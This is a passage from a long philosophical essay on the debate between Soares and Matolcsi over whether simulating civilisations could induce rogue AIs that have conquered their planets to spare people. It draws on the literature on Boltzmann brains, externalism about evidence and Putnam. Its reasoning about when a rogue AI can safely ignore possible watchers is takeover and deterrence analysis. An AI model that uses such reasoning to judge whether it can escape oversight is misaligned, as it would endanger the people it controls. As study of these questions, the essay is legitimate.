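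This weakens the gas analogy considerably. The two trillion trillion bits in the gas are spread over the positions of individual molecules. Someone who checks only the temperature and pressure would get the same readings from an invented arrangement as from a real one. Detecting the difference would require tracking every molecule and running the physics backward. A young AI has no record of every molecule in its world's past and could not do the calculation if it had one. It does know a lot about its planet's biology, geology and politics, and simulators could get the proportions of those features wrong. The number of bits of evidence such errors would give the AI is unknown, and it can't be estimated from the number of molecules.

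### Discarding the AIs that can tell

One commenter argued that an AI with a good prior should be able to tell whether it is the kind of AI that would exist in base reality or the kind that only simulators would make. Soares replied that the simulators would discard every AI that could tell this from the start. Matolcsi thought it would be easy to make AIs that could not tell the difference.

In the example, suppose every candidate knows P, and the simulators discard all those whose histories are not among the 1,024. About one candidate in a million survives. If the simulators do not replace the ones they discard, the odds do not change. There are still about two simulated AIs with real histories for every million real ones, so an AI with a real history still puts the odds of being simulated at 1 in 524,288. The discarded AIs already knew they were simulated, so removing them gives the remaining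 ones no new evidence about whether they are real.

Discarding candidates helps only if the simulators keep drawing until enough pass. If they continue until two have passed for each real AI, the histories of the surviving candidates match P exactly, and even an AI that knows P should have a credence of 2/3 that it is simulated. The simulators then have to draw about two million candidates for each real AI, up from two.

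The simulators could reach the same odds without discarding anyone, by running two million simulations for each real AI. Each doubling of k offsets one bit, so a penalty of 20 bits takes 20 doublings. Discarding candidates does not reduce the number the simulators have to draw, but it could greatly reduce the rewards they owe. An AI that can tell it is in a simulation has a strong reason to earn the reward, so without discarding, the simulators might owe ten planets to each of two million AIs. With discarding, they would owe 20 planets in all for each real AI. That answers part of Soares's complaint about the cost of paying so many AIs.

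The search itself could still take a lot of computation. If the simulators can tell from a candidate's starting conditions that it is unsuitable, they can reject it before running anything. If they can tell only after the simulated civilisation builds its AI and the AI examines its world, they have to simulate a whole history for every candidate they reject. Matolcsi also wants everyone in the simulations to end up glad to have existed, so his simulators could not just switch off a rejected world full of people. With a penalty of 1,000 bits, no search would ever find even one candidate.

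Removing the AIs that are certain they are simulated leaves the ones that only suspect it. Suppose one real history is ten times as common among the simulated AIs as among the real ones. If there are two simulations for each real AI, an AI with that history should put the odds of being simulated at 20 to 1, but it isn't certain, so it isn't removed. To fix this, the simulators would have to know they were overproducing that history and keep only one in ten of the candidates that have it. Discarding candidates also can't add a real history that the simulators never produce.

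### The bet and the concession

After Soares accepted the $100 bet, he and Matolcsi began drafting statements for the judges in private, and Soares changed his mind before they finished. Matolcsi later wrote that trying to make the statements clear enough for the judges had made this conversation much more productive than the public one.

Soares said in the comments under Matolcsi's post that Matolcsi had convinced him of two things. One was that the simulators' uncertainty need not make their simulations physically improbable. They may be very uncertain about which AIs are real, but the computers that run their simulations sit on ordinary branches that grew out of the big bang, just as Earth does. The example above also shows this, since there are two simulations for each real AI however many plausible histories the simulators choose from.

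The concession also covered a case in which the simulators do not have to guess. They could look in their own territory for planets where life had evolved without their help, wait until the inhabitants were about to launch a rogue AI, and use that AI as their sample. Physics would have produced its history in the same way as any other. Soares noted that there might be no such aliens nearby, and that hiding from them might take a lot of resources. But he accepted that some worlds could have neither problem, and thought this was enough for Matolcsi's argument.

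Soares also conceded that an AI might have reason to accept the simulators' offer even if their distribution of AIs was a poor match for the real one. The simulations would have to be convincing, and the AIs would have to be unable to predict any difference between the goals of real AIs and those of simulated ones. If they all accepted, they would together control more of the multiverse than if they all refused. Each AI could therefore expect to gain, as long as it could not tell whether it was real or simulated. Soares called his earlier claim that the simulators could not concentrate on sufficiently real AIs "straightforwardly incorrect".

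The case of the aliens makes the simulators' distribution match, but it limits how many samples they can get. Let f be the fraction of all rogue AIs that arise on planets a friendly civilisation is secretly watching. If the watchers hide perfectly and the watched planets are typical, an AI's odds of being watched are

f / (1 − f).

There is no penalty in bits, but f has to be 2/3 for the odds to reach 2 to 1. The simulators cannot raise f at will, because they have to take the planets they find. Matolcsi thinks the nearest expanding alien civilisation is probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise someone would already have taken Earth. If rogue AIs expand as well, a successful civilisation might have to search an enormous volume of space to find even one rogue AI about to appear. It could get as many samples as it liked by starting life on empty planets, but it would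 then be choosing the starting conditions, and Soares's objection about the gas ten minutes ago would apply again.

An AI on a watched planet could be certain, correctly, that it was in base reality, because nobody is simulating the planet. It would still receive the reward if it spared the people there. To ignore the offer safely, it would need to be confident that nobody more powerful was watching, and Soares's argument about simple explanations gives it no obvious reason for that confidence.

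Soares did not accept the plan as a whole. He thought the case of the aliens reduced it to a simpler one, in which rogue AIs sell the people they have conquered to whoever will buy them. The simulators could introduce themselves, buy the survivors for one star and hand over a second as a gift, rather than hide and then pay an AI two stars for sparing one. Soares expected some buyers to be kind, but he thought others would want people for reasons of their own, so the outcome was more likely to be strange than good. He conceded that he had been wrong to dismiss as vanishingly small the share of aliens who would act on an agreement rather than a whim.

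Matolcsi still wanted successful civilisations to run some artificial simulations as well. An AI in base reality might eventually discover that no friendly aliens were within its reach. If it knew that civilisations also ran simulations on computers, it could not tell from that discovery whether it was in one.

### An objection to the concession

A commenter thought that Soares had conceded too much. If the simulators are far more uncertain than physics requires, most of the histories they consider do not occur anywhere in base reality. They cannot favor the ones that do, because their distribution already reflects everything they know. So nearly all the simulations they run should differ from base reality. An ideal reasoner that used the Solomonoff prior would expect this before it looked around. If it then found no such difference in its world, it could rule out nearly all the simulations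 it might have been in.

The commenter also described an extreme case in which the reasoner's world occurs on one branch of base reality, and no simulators on any branch happen to have simulated a world exactly like it. The reasoner would conclude, correctly, that it could not be in a simulation.

In the example with a billion plausible histories, this reasoner is the AI that knows P, and its odds of being simulated are tiny. But the commenter acknowledged that the argument requires the reasoner to tell a very good simulation from a perfect one, which no limited mind can do. An AI that cannot tell them apart has not ruled anything out. The commenter suggested treating such an AI as if it were an ideal reasoner whose observations happen to fit base reality exactly, but was open to being told why that was wrong.

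The suggestion gives the wrong answer in the example. About two-thirds of the AIs that know only what the simulators know are simulated, and nearly all of the simulated ones have histories that physics never produces. If every AI in this group assumed that a perfect check would have confirmed its history as real, each would conclude that it was almost certainly in base reality, and about two-thirds would be wrong. An AI that cannot do the check has to allow for both results.

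Soares partly agreed with the objection. He wrote that the entropy argument shows it would be hard, even for superintelligent simulators, to fool a superintelligence about where it is in the multiverse. They might manage it by interfering with its checks on its own reasoning, but he thought this would strain any deal and come close to being a threat. If they could not fool it, their offer would lose most of its value, except where they were watching real aliens. Because simulators could still do that, Soares thought the point made little practical difference. However, his answer concerned a superintelligence, whereas Matolcsi's simulators ask the AI to commit before it becomes one.

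## The AIs that reason the same way and are wrong

Soares's reasoning would mislead some possible minds. Under premise 6, we can dismiss these minds because they do not exist. That may be a fair answer for AIs that nobody builds or simulates. But a simulated AI does exist, so if this reasoning makes it confident that it is in base reality, the reasoning has misled an actual mind.

### Mistakes that nobody makes

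An AI cannot check that its own past is orderly, so it assumes that the check would succeed. We can easily describe an AI for which the check would fail, because it has a detailed and plausible history that neither physics nor any simulator ever produces. If such an AI existed, it would reason like the others and conclude that it was real. Soares argues that this doesn't make the reasoning illegitimate, because there are no such AIs.

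The fictional Sherlock Holmes never doubts that he exists, but that gives a real detective no reason to doubt that she does. Anyone who thinks "I exist" is right, no matter how many fictional people we imagine thinking the same thing.

Soares still called the step inelegant. The formal simplicity prior compares hypotheses that predict the observations, and the AI cannot tell whether "I am real" predicts its own. It therefore has to rely on an informal preference for simple explanations, and Soares would welcome a better theory. He also foresaw an odd objection in which minds that are unsure whether they exist insure one another against the possibility that they do not. He replied that most people don't worry about that possibility, and he expected the same of AIs.

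Premise 6 covers fewer AIs than the confidence claim does, because the simulators run some of the candidates they consider, and even a candidate they later reject exists while it is running.

The premise also requires that physics produce no misled minds. Soares places Boltzmann brains in the void between branches, where they have almost no weight under quantum theory. But they might also form on ordinary branches, long after the stars have burned out.

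### A universe full of Boltzmann brains

In 1998 astronomers found strong evidence that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is that empty space contains a fixed amount of energy. *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (Carroll, 2017) explains why this worries cosmologists. If so, the universe would expand forever and its matter would thin out, but quantum effects would keep it very slightly warm. Given enough time, particles might come together by chance in almost any arrangement, including a working human brain. Small accidents are far more common than large ones, so lone brains would vastly outnumber planets full of people. Some would have exactly the memories and experiences of a person alive today.

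Researchers still dispute whether this would happen. Carroll and two colleagues have argued that empty space would settle into a quantum state in which nothing changes, so no brains would form. Others disagree with them about what counts as something happening in such a state.

Observers can't rule out being a chance fluctuation by looking around. Carroll imagines a scientist who checks that her radio telescope picks up the faint radiation left over from the big bang, waits a second, and finds it still there. A chance fluctuation would almost certainly have vanished by then. A colleague answers that in a universe like this, nearly everyone who remembers making that check is also a fluctuation, and their memory of waiting a second is false like the rest of their memories.

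If the universe contains many Boltzmann brains whose experiences exactly match a person's, Elga's indifference principle requires her to be almost certain that she is one of them. Almost nobody accepts this conclusion, but philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong.

### Losing the reasons for a belief

Carroll argues that someone who concludes she is a Boltzmann brain undermines her own reasons for thinking so. She reached the conclusion by trusting what she remembers of physics. But if she is a Boltzmann brain, those memories formed by chance, and she has no reason to trust them or to believe in a universe full of Boltzmann brains. Carroll calls a theory that predicts such a universe cognitively unstable, meaning that nobody could believe it with good reason. He recommends giving any cosmology in which Boltzmann brains dominate a prior of zero, or very close to it. He does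 not claim to have evidence against these cosmologies, and accepts that one of them might be true.

Dogramaci (2019), in *Does my total evidence support that I'm a Boltzmann Brain?*, uses the same observation differently. He accepts the cosmology but rejects the step from "most minds like mine are Boltzmann brains" to "I am probably one", because such steps are unsafe for anyone who knows something more specific about themselves. Most people in a hospital ward at night are patients, but a nurse on duty there should not conclude that she is probably a patient. Similarly, the evidence that suggests a universe full of Boltzmann brains includes a great deal of evidence that one has a body and lives on Earth.

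The obvious objection is that the Boltzmann brains have the same evidence. Dogramaci grants this and says that they too should conclude that they are ordinary people. He admits it is unsettling that they would all be rational even though nearly all would be wrong. His view is very close to the confidence claim, except that here the mistaken minds exist.

Dogramaci does not think that everyone may reason this way. In his contrasting case, the subjects of a drug trial know that 90% of them have received a drug that makes people hallucinate an apple on a table, while the rest have received a placebo. A subject who seems to see an apple should conclude that she is probably hallucinating, even if she is one of the 10% and the apple is there. Someone who decides that he is a Boltzmann brain can no longer trust the physics that persuaded him, but she can still trust what she knows about the trial,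 because that knowledge does not depend on whether there is an apple.

### Elga's pill bottle

Elga defended his indifference principle in 2004, but in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* (2025) he leaves open whether any such principle is true and argues that the supposed instability is an illusion either way. He describes someone who swallows a pill from a bottle that she believes contains aspirin. She then reads the label, which describes Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles. Neither belief about what she took seems stable, because if she believes she took Labelscramble, she cannot trust her reading of the label, and if she believes she did not, she should trust it and conclude that she did.

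She can resolve the puzzle by asking how likely she was to see those words under each hypothesis. Suppose she knew beforehand that the bottle was accurately labeled and that only Labelscramble could make her misread it. If she had taken some other pill, she would have read the label correctly and would not have seen the word "Labelscramble". She should therefore be certain that she took the drug. Her reason comes from what she knew before she looked, so it still holds after she discovers that she cannot read labels.

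In another version, Labelscramble makes people see 100 random characters, which are nearly always gibberish, and the bottle may also have the wrong label. A readable label is then strong evidence that the bottle has the wrong label and that she did not take Labelscramble.

Elga thinks the Boltzmann-brain case may resemble this last version. A Boltzmann brain forms by chance and could have almost any jumble of sensations, so it is much less likely than a human to have orderly experiences. If the indifference principle is true, nearly everyone in a large universe is a Boltzmann brain, and hardly any of them have orderly experiences. Someone with orderly experiences should then conclude that the universe is too small to contain Boltzmann brains, even if astronomy seems to show otherwise. In *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, Page (2017) likewise holds that ordinary probability is enough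 to reject theories in which Boltzmann brains dominate. He agrees with Carroll that these theories are unstable, but thinks they can be rejected without that argument.

In *Why I Am Not a Boltzmann Brain*, Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2025) also rely on how orderly our experiences are, but they reject indifference. They start from a low prior for being a Boltzmann brain and ask whether the evidence could raise it. If the prior odds were 1 to 100, a person's evidence would have to be 100 times as likely for a Boltzmann brain as for an ordinary observer before she should find the two equally credible. They argue that her evidence is less likely for a Boltzmann brain, so it should lower her odds of being one. On their view, she can believe that the universe is full of Boltzmann brains and remain confident that she is not one.

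Dogramaci and Schoenfield also argue that indifference has an absurd consequence. Suppose a woman takes it as given that she is an ordinary observer whose senses work. They show that, if a Boltzmann brain's experiences give it no information about the universe, indifference would still keep her credence that most brains with her evidence are Boltzmann brains below 1/2, whatever she observed.

Pittard, in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, replies that this argument rests on subtle confusions and that indifference has no such consequence. He agrees that nobody should conclude that they are a Boltzmann brain. Their only reason would be what human scientists have said, which a Boltzmann brain doesn't know. He thinks the more serious worry is that the scientific evidence is misleading in some other way.

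### Whether these defences work against simulation

An AI might conclude from what it knows about physics, computers and the likely aims of advanced civilisations that it is probably simulated. Carroll's argument applies only if that conclusion undermines the AI's reasons for it. In a simulation that ran from the big bang, the AI's memories record a history that took place, and its physics textbooks report experiments that somebody did. If the simulation started last week, the AI's older memories would be false, but the simulators would have modelled them on a world like their own. If they did that well, the AI would still be roughly right about what computers can do and why a civilisation might simulate AIs.

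An AI in Matolcsi's scenario is therefore more like a subject in the drug trial than a Boltzmann brain. It can conclude that it is probably simulated and still keep most of its reasons for thinking so. The comparison is weaker if the simulators' world may be very different from the one the AI sees. Even then, Elga's pill bottle example shows that a belief can be stable while casting doubt on some of the evidence for it.

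The argument from orderly experience fails more clearly. Suppose one in a thousand AIs in base reality has experiences of a certain orderly kind, but only one in a billion Boltzmann brains does. Having such experiences then divides an AI's odds of being a Boltzmann brain by a million. But if one in a thousand simulated AIs has them too, the AI's odds of being simulated rather than in base reality stay the same. A Boltzmann brain has orderly experiences only by luck, whereas simulators can make sure that every AI they run has them.

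For the same reason, an AI cannot argue that there are few simulations in the way Elga argues from orderly experience that the universe is small. Boltzmann brains would make orderly minds rare, so having an orderly mind is evidence against a universe full of Boltzmann brains. Simulations that resemble base reality would not make orderly minds rarer, so having one is not evidence that there are few simulations. Only a difference between the simulators' distribution and the base distribution could provide such evidence.

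Rejecting the Boltzmann-brain hypothesis could make simulation more credible. Elga considers a case where the evidence for a large universe is so strong that an ordinary human in a small one could hardly expect to see it. Other strange hypotheses might then gain more credibility than the Boltzmann-brain hypothesis does. One of his examples is that alien scientists are generating one's experiences, as if one were a brain in a vat. Pittard's worry about misleading evidence supports a similar conclusion. An AI that sees apparent proof of countless Boltzmann brains could reasonably wonder whether somebody arranged for it to see that proof.

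The AI can't simply adopt Dogramaci and Schoenfield's low prior for simulation, starting out very confident that it is in base reality and pointing out that nothing it sees counts against this. Dogramaci and Schoenfield assume that philosophers have already answered the traditional arguments for doubting one's senses, and they use the low prior to deal with a new argument. Soares and Matolcsi disagree about whether an AI should give simulation a low prior in the first place. Similarly, a subject in the drug trial who knows that 90% of subjects got the drug can't simply start out confident that she got the placebo.

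### What simulated AIs believe on average

Some simulated AIs could follow good evidence and still be confident that they are in base reality. But if simulated AIs are common, this can't happen to all of them. To show this, suppose for now that there are finitely many AIs and that each counts equally.

An AI's prior is right if it matches how common simulated AIs are and how often real and simulated AIs have each kind of evidence. Given evidence X, an AI with the right prior has credence p(X) that it is simulated, where p(X) is the fraction of AIs with evidence X that are simulated.

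1. Let w(X) be the fraction of all AIs that have evidence X. The average of p over all AIs, written E[p], is the sum of w(X) × p(X). This equals the fraction of all AIs that are simulated, which is the prior.
2. The AIs that have evidence X and are simulated make up a fraction w(X) × p(X) of all AIs.
3. To average p over simulated AIs only, weight each p(X) by that fraction and divide by the total. The result is the sum of w(X) × p(X)², divided by the sum of w(X) × p(X), or

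average credence among simulated AIs = E[p²] / E[p].

4. The average of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so E[p²] is at least E[p]². Dividing both by E[p] shows that the average among simulated AIs is at least E[p], the prior.

If two-thirds of AIs are simulated, the simulated ones must on average have a credence of at least 2/3 that they are simulated. That average is exactly 2/3 if the evidence never changes anyone's credence, and higher if the evidence helps AIs tell whether they are simulated.

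Here is an example with 300 AIs, of which 200 are simulated.

| What the AI finds | Simulated AIs | Real AIs | Credence that it is simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs that its world is fake | 90 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Nothing either way | 100 | 50 | 0.67 |
| Signs that its world is real | 10 | 40 | 0.20 |

The average credence in being simulated is about 0.75 among the simulated AIs and 0.50 among the real ones. Only ten of the simulated AIs, or one in twenty, are 80% confident that they are real. They reasoned correctly, but the evidence they happened to find was misleading.

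Correct reasoning also limits how many simulated AIs can be very confident that they are real. If an AI's evidence makes it 95% confident that it is in base reality, at least 19 of every 20 AIs with that evidence must be real. The example has only 100 real AIs, so at most five of the 200 simulated AIs (2.5%) could be that confident. For every simulated AI to be at least 95% confident, no more than 5% of all AIs could be simulated. If more simulated AIs are this confident than these limits allow, some of the AIs must be using the wrong prior or reasoning badly from the right one.

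Limited computing power doesn't change this, because the derivation still works when X stands for only the evidence an AI can use. Premise 6 allows an AI to assume that a calculation it cannot do would have favored base reality, but an AI that assumes this is no longer using the right probabilities. If all 300 AIs made that assumption, 200 of them would be wrong.

Discarding AIs that can tell they are simulated doesn't support the confidence claim either. If the simulators discard the 90 that find signs of fakery, 110 simulated AIs and 100 real ones remain, so the right prior for being simulated falls to about 0.52. The remaining simulated AIs have an average credence of about 0.62 that they are simulated, which is again above the prior. Premise 6 also makes no difference, because the averages never included AIs that do not exist.

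The result applies to false pasts as well as to simulations. If half of all AIs were in simulations that began with invented memories, those AIs would on average have to assign a credence of at least 1/2 to having a false past. This is a problem for the confidence claim even if "real" refers to an AI's history, the sense that best fits Soares's wording. The result does not undermine the weaker claim that each AI is either in base reality or in a convincing simulation, but that claim gives none of them a reason to ignore the simulators.

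### Weight instead of number

Soares's best defence is to deny that each AI counts equally. The derivation works just as well if w(X) is a fraction of the AIs' total measure instead of their number. Suppose each simulated AI has a hundredth of the measure of a real one. The 200 simulated AIs then have the same total measure as two real ones, and the right prior for being simulated is 2/102, or about 0.02. With no evidence either way, all 300 AIs could be 98% confident that they are in base reality. Two-thirds of them would be wrong, but those AIs would have only 2% of the total measure.

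People who accept the many-worlds interpretation already reason this way. Suppose a physicist watches ten atoms, one after another, each with a 90% chance of decaying within the hour. There are 1,024 possible sequences of results, and on this interpretation a version of her sees each one. Five atoms or fewer decay in 638 of the sequences, so if she expects more than five to decay, she is wrong in most of them. But those 638 sequences have a combined weight of only about 0.0016, and nobody would call her expectation unreasonable.

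So the existence of mistaken simulated AIs does not by itself refute Soares. But physicists have independent support for quantum weights because the results of repeated experiments match them, and nobody has a comparable test of how much weight a simulated mind has. Quantum weights also do not favor base reality by themselves, so Soares needs another reason to give simulated minds less weight, and description length may not provide one.

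McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, discuss Algorithmic Idealism, a theory that goes further and does not rely on counting at all. One author defends it and the other attacks it. According to the theory, a person at any moment is a pattern of information with no particular place in a physical world. Asking whether she is an ordinary person or a Boltzmann brain is like asking whether the number five is the fingers of her left hand or of her right. She can sensibly ask only what she will experience next, and a version of the Solomonoff prior gives the probabilities. Experiences that continue the pattern in a simple way are more likely, so however many Boltzmann brains there are, she should expect an ordinary day and not the sudden disintegration that awaits a Boltzmann brain.

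The critic objects that it is unclear what these chances apply to. If a self is something that jumps from one pattern to another, a woman's self could jump into a Boltzmann brain while her brother was talking to her. He would notice nothing, and it is unclear who or what he would then be talking to. A self could instead be a loose grouping of patterns, but the critic thinks patterns can be grouped only by placing them in a physical world, which the theory does not allow at the fundamental level.

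Even if the theory can answer this objection, it helps Soares less than it seems to. A simulated AI's next moment would usually continue the pattern of its past, as a real AI's would, whereas a Boltzmann brain's would break it. An AI that accepted the theory would stop asking whether it was simulated, but it would have to ask how likely someone was to appear and reward it if it spared the people on its planet. To answer that, it would need to know whether a future with simulators takes more bits to describe than one without them, which dxu and Matolcsi already disagreed about.

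## Whether a real AI has evidence that a simulated one lacks

If a real AI has evidence that most simulated AIs lack, it can be confident that it is real, and the same reasoning won't mislead many simulated AIs. That evidence might be some detail of its world that simulators rarely reproduce. Some philosophers also think a real AI would have more evidence than a simulated one even if their experiences were exactly alike, because the real AI sees real things.

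### Seeing a star and seeming to see one

Internalists about evidence hold that two people whose experiences are exactly alike have the same evidence. Externalists hold that a person's evidence can also depend on the world around her. The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends a strong form of externalism, often written E = K, on which a person's evidence is everything she knows and nothing else. People can know only what is true. A woman who sees a dagger on a table can know that a dagger is there, and that fact is then part of her evidence. A woman who hallucinates a dagger that looks just the same knows only that there seems to be one.

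Williamson measures how well a person's evidence supports a claim by how probable the claim is given everything the person knows. Anything the person knows therefore has a probability of 1, and anything their knowledge rules out has a probability of 0.

Suppose one real AI and two simulated AIs each point a telescope at the sky and receive identical images of a star. Each knows that two-thirds of the AIs in its position are simulated. For an internalist, all three have learned only that there seems to be a star. They were as likely to learn this in a simulation as in base reality, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and each should keep a credence of 2/3 that it is simulated. On Williamson's view, the real AI can also know that it is looking at a ball of hot gas many light years away. A simulated AI cannot have this evidence, because its images come from the simulators' computer. The likelihood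 ratio for the real AI's evidence is therefore 0, and the probability that it is simulated falls from 2/3 to 0. The simulated AIs know only that there seems to be a star, so they stay at 2/3.

The example assumes that a simulated star is not a star. Chalmers, who thinks simulated objects are real objects made of bits, could say that all three AIs see a star and know that they do. The real AI would then have no extra evidence unless it also knew that its star was not made of bits.

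Even if Williamson is right, his view that E = K does not support Soares's claim that every candidate would be confident that it is real. E = K justifies that confidence only for AIs in base reality. A simulated AI that was just as confident would have misjudged its own evidence.

It is also doubtful that the real AI would know it was looking at a star. Chalmers's zoo visitor, who has learned that nine out of ten zebras are holograms, does not seem to know that the animal in front of her is a zebra, even if it is one. An AI with good reason to think that most AIs receiving such images are simulated may be in the same position. If so, the star is not part of its evidence even on Williamson's view, and its credence should stay at 2/3. To avoid this, an externalist has to say that the AI still knows it is seeing a star despite what it has learned about simulations, which is very close to what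 the externalist set out to show.

### Weatherson's objections to Bostrom

Bostrom's indifference principle applies only if a person's evidence makes it neither more nor less likely that she is simulated. In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson gives three reasons to doubt that people's evidence meets this condition.

Evidence may include more than experience. Besides Williamson's view, Weatherson mentions W. V. O. Quine's view that a person's evidence is the stimulation of her sense organs. A simulated woman has no eyes, so she could not have the evidence that light is striking her eyes. Quine's view is harder to apply to an AI. If an AI's sense organ is a camera, a simulated AI does not have one, and so lacks the evidence that a real AI gets through its camera. But if an AI's evidence begins where signals enter its processor, simulators could send their AI exactly the signals that a real one receives.

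Pieces of evidence that are uninformative separately can also be informative together. Suppose an AI has two sensors, each of which shows red half the time and green half the time, both in base reality and in the simulation. Neither reading alone is evidence of whether the AI is simulated. But if the readings are independent in base reality and always agree in the simulation, two reds have a probability of 1/4 in base reality and 1/2 in the simulation. Seeing two reds therefore doubles the odds that the AI is simulated.

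Finally, lacking a reason to think that the evidence favors either side doesn't give us a reason to think that it favors neither. Weatherson illustrates this with an invented word, "suman". A woman remembers stubbing her toe last night while drinking beer, watching baseball and listening to bootleg recordings, and is confident that hardly anyone else has had exactly that experience. A suman is either a human who has had the experience or a simulated person who has not. If more than 90% of people are simulated, at least 85% of people are sumans, because almost nobody has had the experience.

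Suppose the woman sets her credences by these proportions, at 0.9 for being simulated and 0.85 for being a suman. These add up to 1.75, so her credence in being both must be at least 0.75. But a simulated suman has not had the experience, so she would have to be at least 75% confident that she did not stub her toe in that way, although she knows that she did.

So the woman cannot use proportions for both "simulated" and "suman", and Bostrom needs a reason to use them only for "simulated". He could say that "suman" is a contrived category and "human" a natural one. Weatherson thinks this reply would weaken Bostrom's case, because ordinary evidence should bear most on natural categories. Weatherson concludes only that people can be confident that they are human without being irrational, not that they must be confident.

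Bostrom (2005), in *The simulation argument*, responds to Weatherson on externalism and on contrived words, and distinguishes his argument from older ones about brains in vats. A traditional sceptic only points out that we cannot rule out being a brain in a vat, whereas Bostrom grants most of what we believe about the world and argues that those beliefs give us a specific reason to suspect that we are simulated. An externalist might answer the traditional sceptic by saying that she knows she has hands, but this leaves open whether she still knows it once she has good evidence that most people with experiences like hers are simulated.

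### Evidence an AI cannot tell it has

Internalists object that evidence is supposed to guide belief, and that a difference an AI cannot detect cannot guide its beliefs. If the three AIs with telescopes run the same program on the same images, they arrive at the same credence. Because the program has only the images to work with, a rule such as "conclude that you are real if you see a star" would lead all three to conclude that they are real, and two would be wrong. Any program that gives the simulated AIs a credence of 2/3 that they are simulated will give the real one the same credence.

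Externalists reply that people do not always know what their evidence is. A sober woman can know that she is sober, even though a drunk man may be sure that he is sober too. Similarly, a simulated AI's failure to notice that it is simulated does not prove that a real AI cannot know that it is real. The comparison is imperfect, though, because drink has impaired the man's judgment and nothing has impaired the simulated AI's.

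Externalism also has a strange consequence for an AI that has not yet looked at the sky. It gives a credence of 1/3 to being real, in which case looking will lower the probability that it is simulated to 0. It gives a credence of 2/3 to being simulated, in which case that probability will stay at 2/3. The average it should expect after looking is

1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9,

or about 0.44. The AI can therefore expect to be reassured before it looks, and nothing it could see would make it more worried. Ordinary evidence does not work like this. If a negative medical test would lower a patient's probability of being ill, a positive one must raise it. The result comes out differently here because the simulated AIs cannot tell that their evidence is weaker than the real AI's. If they could, they would know at once that they were simulated.

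Matolcsi's proposal needs only the internalists' point about guidance, because the proposal depends on what an AI does, and an AI can act only on differences that its program can detect. Externalism might show that a real AI would be justified in ignoring the simulators, but the AI's simulated counterparts would follow any rule it used to ignore them. Externalism also would not help an AI on the physical planets that Matolcsi keeps in reserve, because the AI could know that its planet is real without knowing whether anyone is watching it.

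### What "simulated" means to a simulated AI

In 1981 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that if someone has always been a brain in a vat, their thought "I am a brain in a vat" cannot be true. His argument can be set out in four steps.

1. A word refers to a thing only if the person using it has the right sort of causal connection to that thing. If an ant crawling over sand happens to leave a trail that looks like Winston Churchill, it has not drawn Churchill, because it has no connection to him.
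2. A brain that has always been in a vat has no such connection to real vats. Its word "vat" refers at most to the vats in its experiences, or to the parts of a program that produce those experiences.
3. So if this brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it is thinking that it is in a vat of that kind, and it is not.
4. If an ordinary person thinks "I am a brain in a vat", that is false too. Both can therefore truly think "I am not a brain in a vat".

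A similar argument applies to an AI that has spent its whole existence in a simulation. It has dealt only with computers in its own world, so on Putnam's view its word "computer" refers to those. It uses "simulated" to mean being in a world run on one of those computers. It is not in such a world, so it is right when it says "I am not simulated". An AI in base reality is also right when it says this. So on Putnam's view, there is a sense in which every candidate could be confident that it is real and be correct.

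But the AI would learn nothing about its location from this. A man who wakes up in an unfamiliar hospital can be certain that the sentence "I am here" is true and have no idea what city he is in. The AI can also rephrase its question and ask whether anyone outside the space it observes controls what happens there, and whether they would reward it for sparing people. People call something a computer because of what it does, whether it is made of silicon or brass gears, so the AI's word "computer" might also apply to the simulators' machine.

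Putnam's argument does not cover every simulated AI. If someone moved an AI from base reality into a simulation yesterday, its word "computer" still refers to the machines it used to know, so its claim not to be simulated is false. The same might be true of an AI that the simulators trained on text written in base reality. People today can refer to Napoleon because a chain of books and conversations connects them to people who met him, and a similar chain might connect the AI's words to real computers and stars.

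### Trusting only some of the evidence

If an AI is simulated, everything it has learned about computers and simulators comes from inside the simulation. The philosopher Jonathan Birch uses this point to accuse Bostrom of selective scepticism. Bostrom asks people to doubt that they are flesh and blood but to keep trusting what they have learned about the limits of computing. Birch sees no reason to think that their evidence about computing is any better than their evidence about their own bodies. He objects that Bostrom has no principle for choosing which evidence to keep, whereas Carroll's worry about cognitive instability was that a belief might destroy the reasons for holding it.

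Chalmers answers a similar objection by arguing that we are probably in a simulation whether or not our evidence about computing power is badly misleading. If it is, a simulation is the most likely reason. If it isn't, Bostrom's argument works. Birch rejects a reply of this kind because, if all of a person's evidence is accurate, so is their evidence that they have a physical body, which makes them much less likely to be simulated than the proportion of simulated people suggests. But when Chalmers applies Bostrom's argument, he assumes only that the evidence about computing is accurate, so the question is again why that evidence should get special treatment.

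Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, illustrates the problem with a woman who wakes in a white room and reads a sign. According to the sign, its author has created ten minds. Nine are simulated squids reading false signs, and the tenth is a human who is not simulated. If the woman believes the whole sign, she should conclude that she is the human. If she does not believe it, she has lost her reason for thinking that the nine simulated minds exist. She can conclude that she is probably simulated only if she believes the sign about the number of simulated minds but not about their all being squids.

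Carlsmith thinks one common version of the simulation argument fails in much the same way. Its proponents picture a real 21st century with many simulated ones in its future, then claim not to know which of these centuries they are in. But they began by placing their own surroundings in the real one. If no simulated person will have exactly the books on Carlsmith's shelf, he can tell which person in the picture he is by looking at his books.

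Carlsmith still suspects that this is cheating. He imagines a scientist about to press a button that will create nine simulated minds with exactly her experiences. She should worry that she is already one of the nine. Now suppose the equipment cannot copy the random specks of light in her field of vision, so each simulated mind will see different ones. He thinks it would be silly for her to stop worrying because of her specks.

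The version he prefers compares whole worlds, starting with how plausible each is before any observations. Suppose there are ten AIs with ten different histories, and nine of the AIs are simulated. An AI that knows its own history can think of ten worlds that fit this description. In one, its history belongs to the real AI, and in each of the others it belongs to a different simulated AI. If nothing about the history makes it more likely to be real, all ten worlds deserve equal credence at the start. The AI's observations occur in all ten, so they don't favor any of them, and its credence that it is real should be 1/10. The formula k × Q(x) / P(x) gives the same odds when k is 9 and the simulators produce the history exactly as often as physics does.

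This largely answers Birch, because the AI now considers every world that fits all of its observations, including worlds where some of them are misleading, instead of picking which evidence to trust. The remaining disagreement is about how much credence each world deserved at the start.

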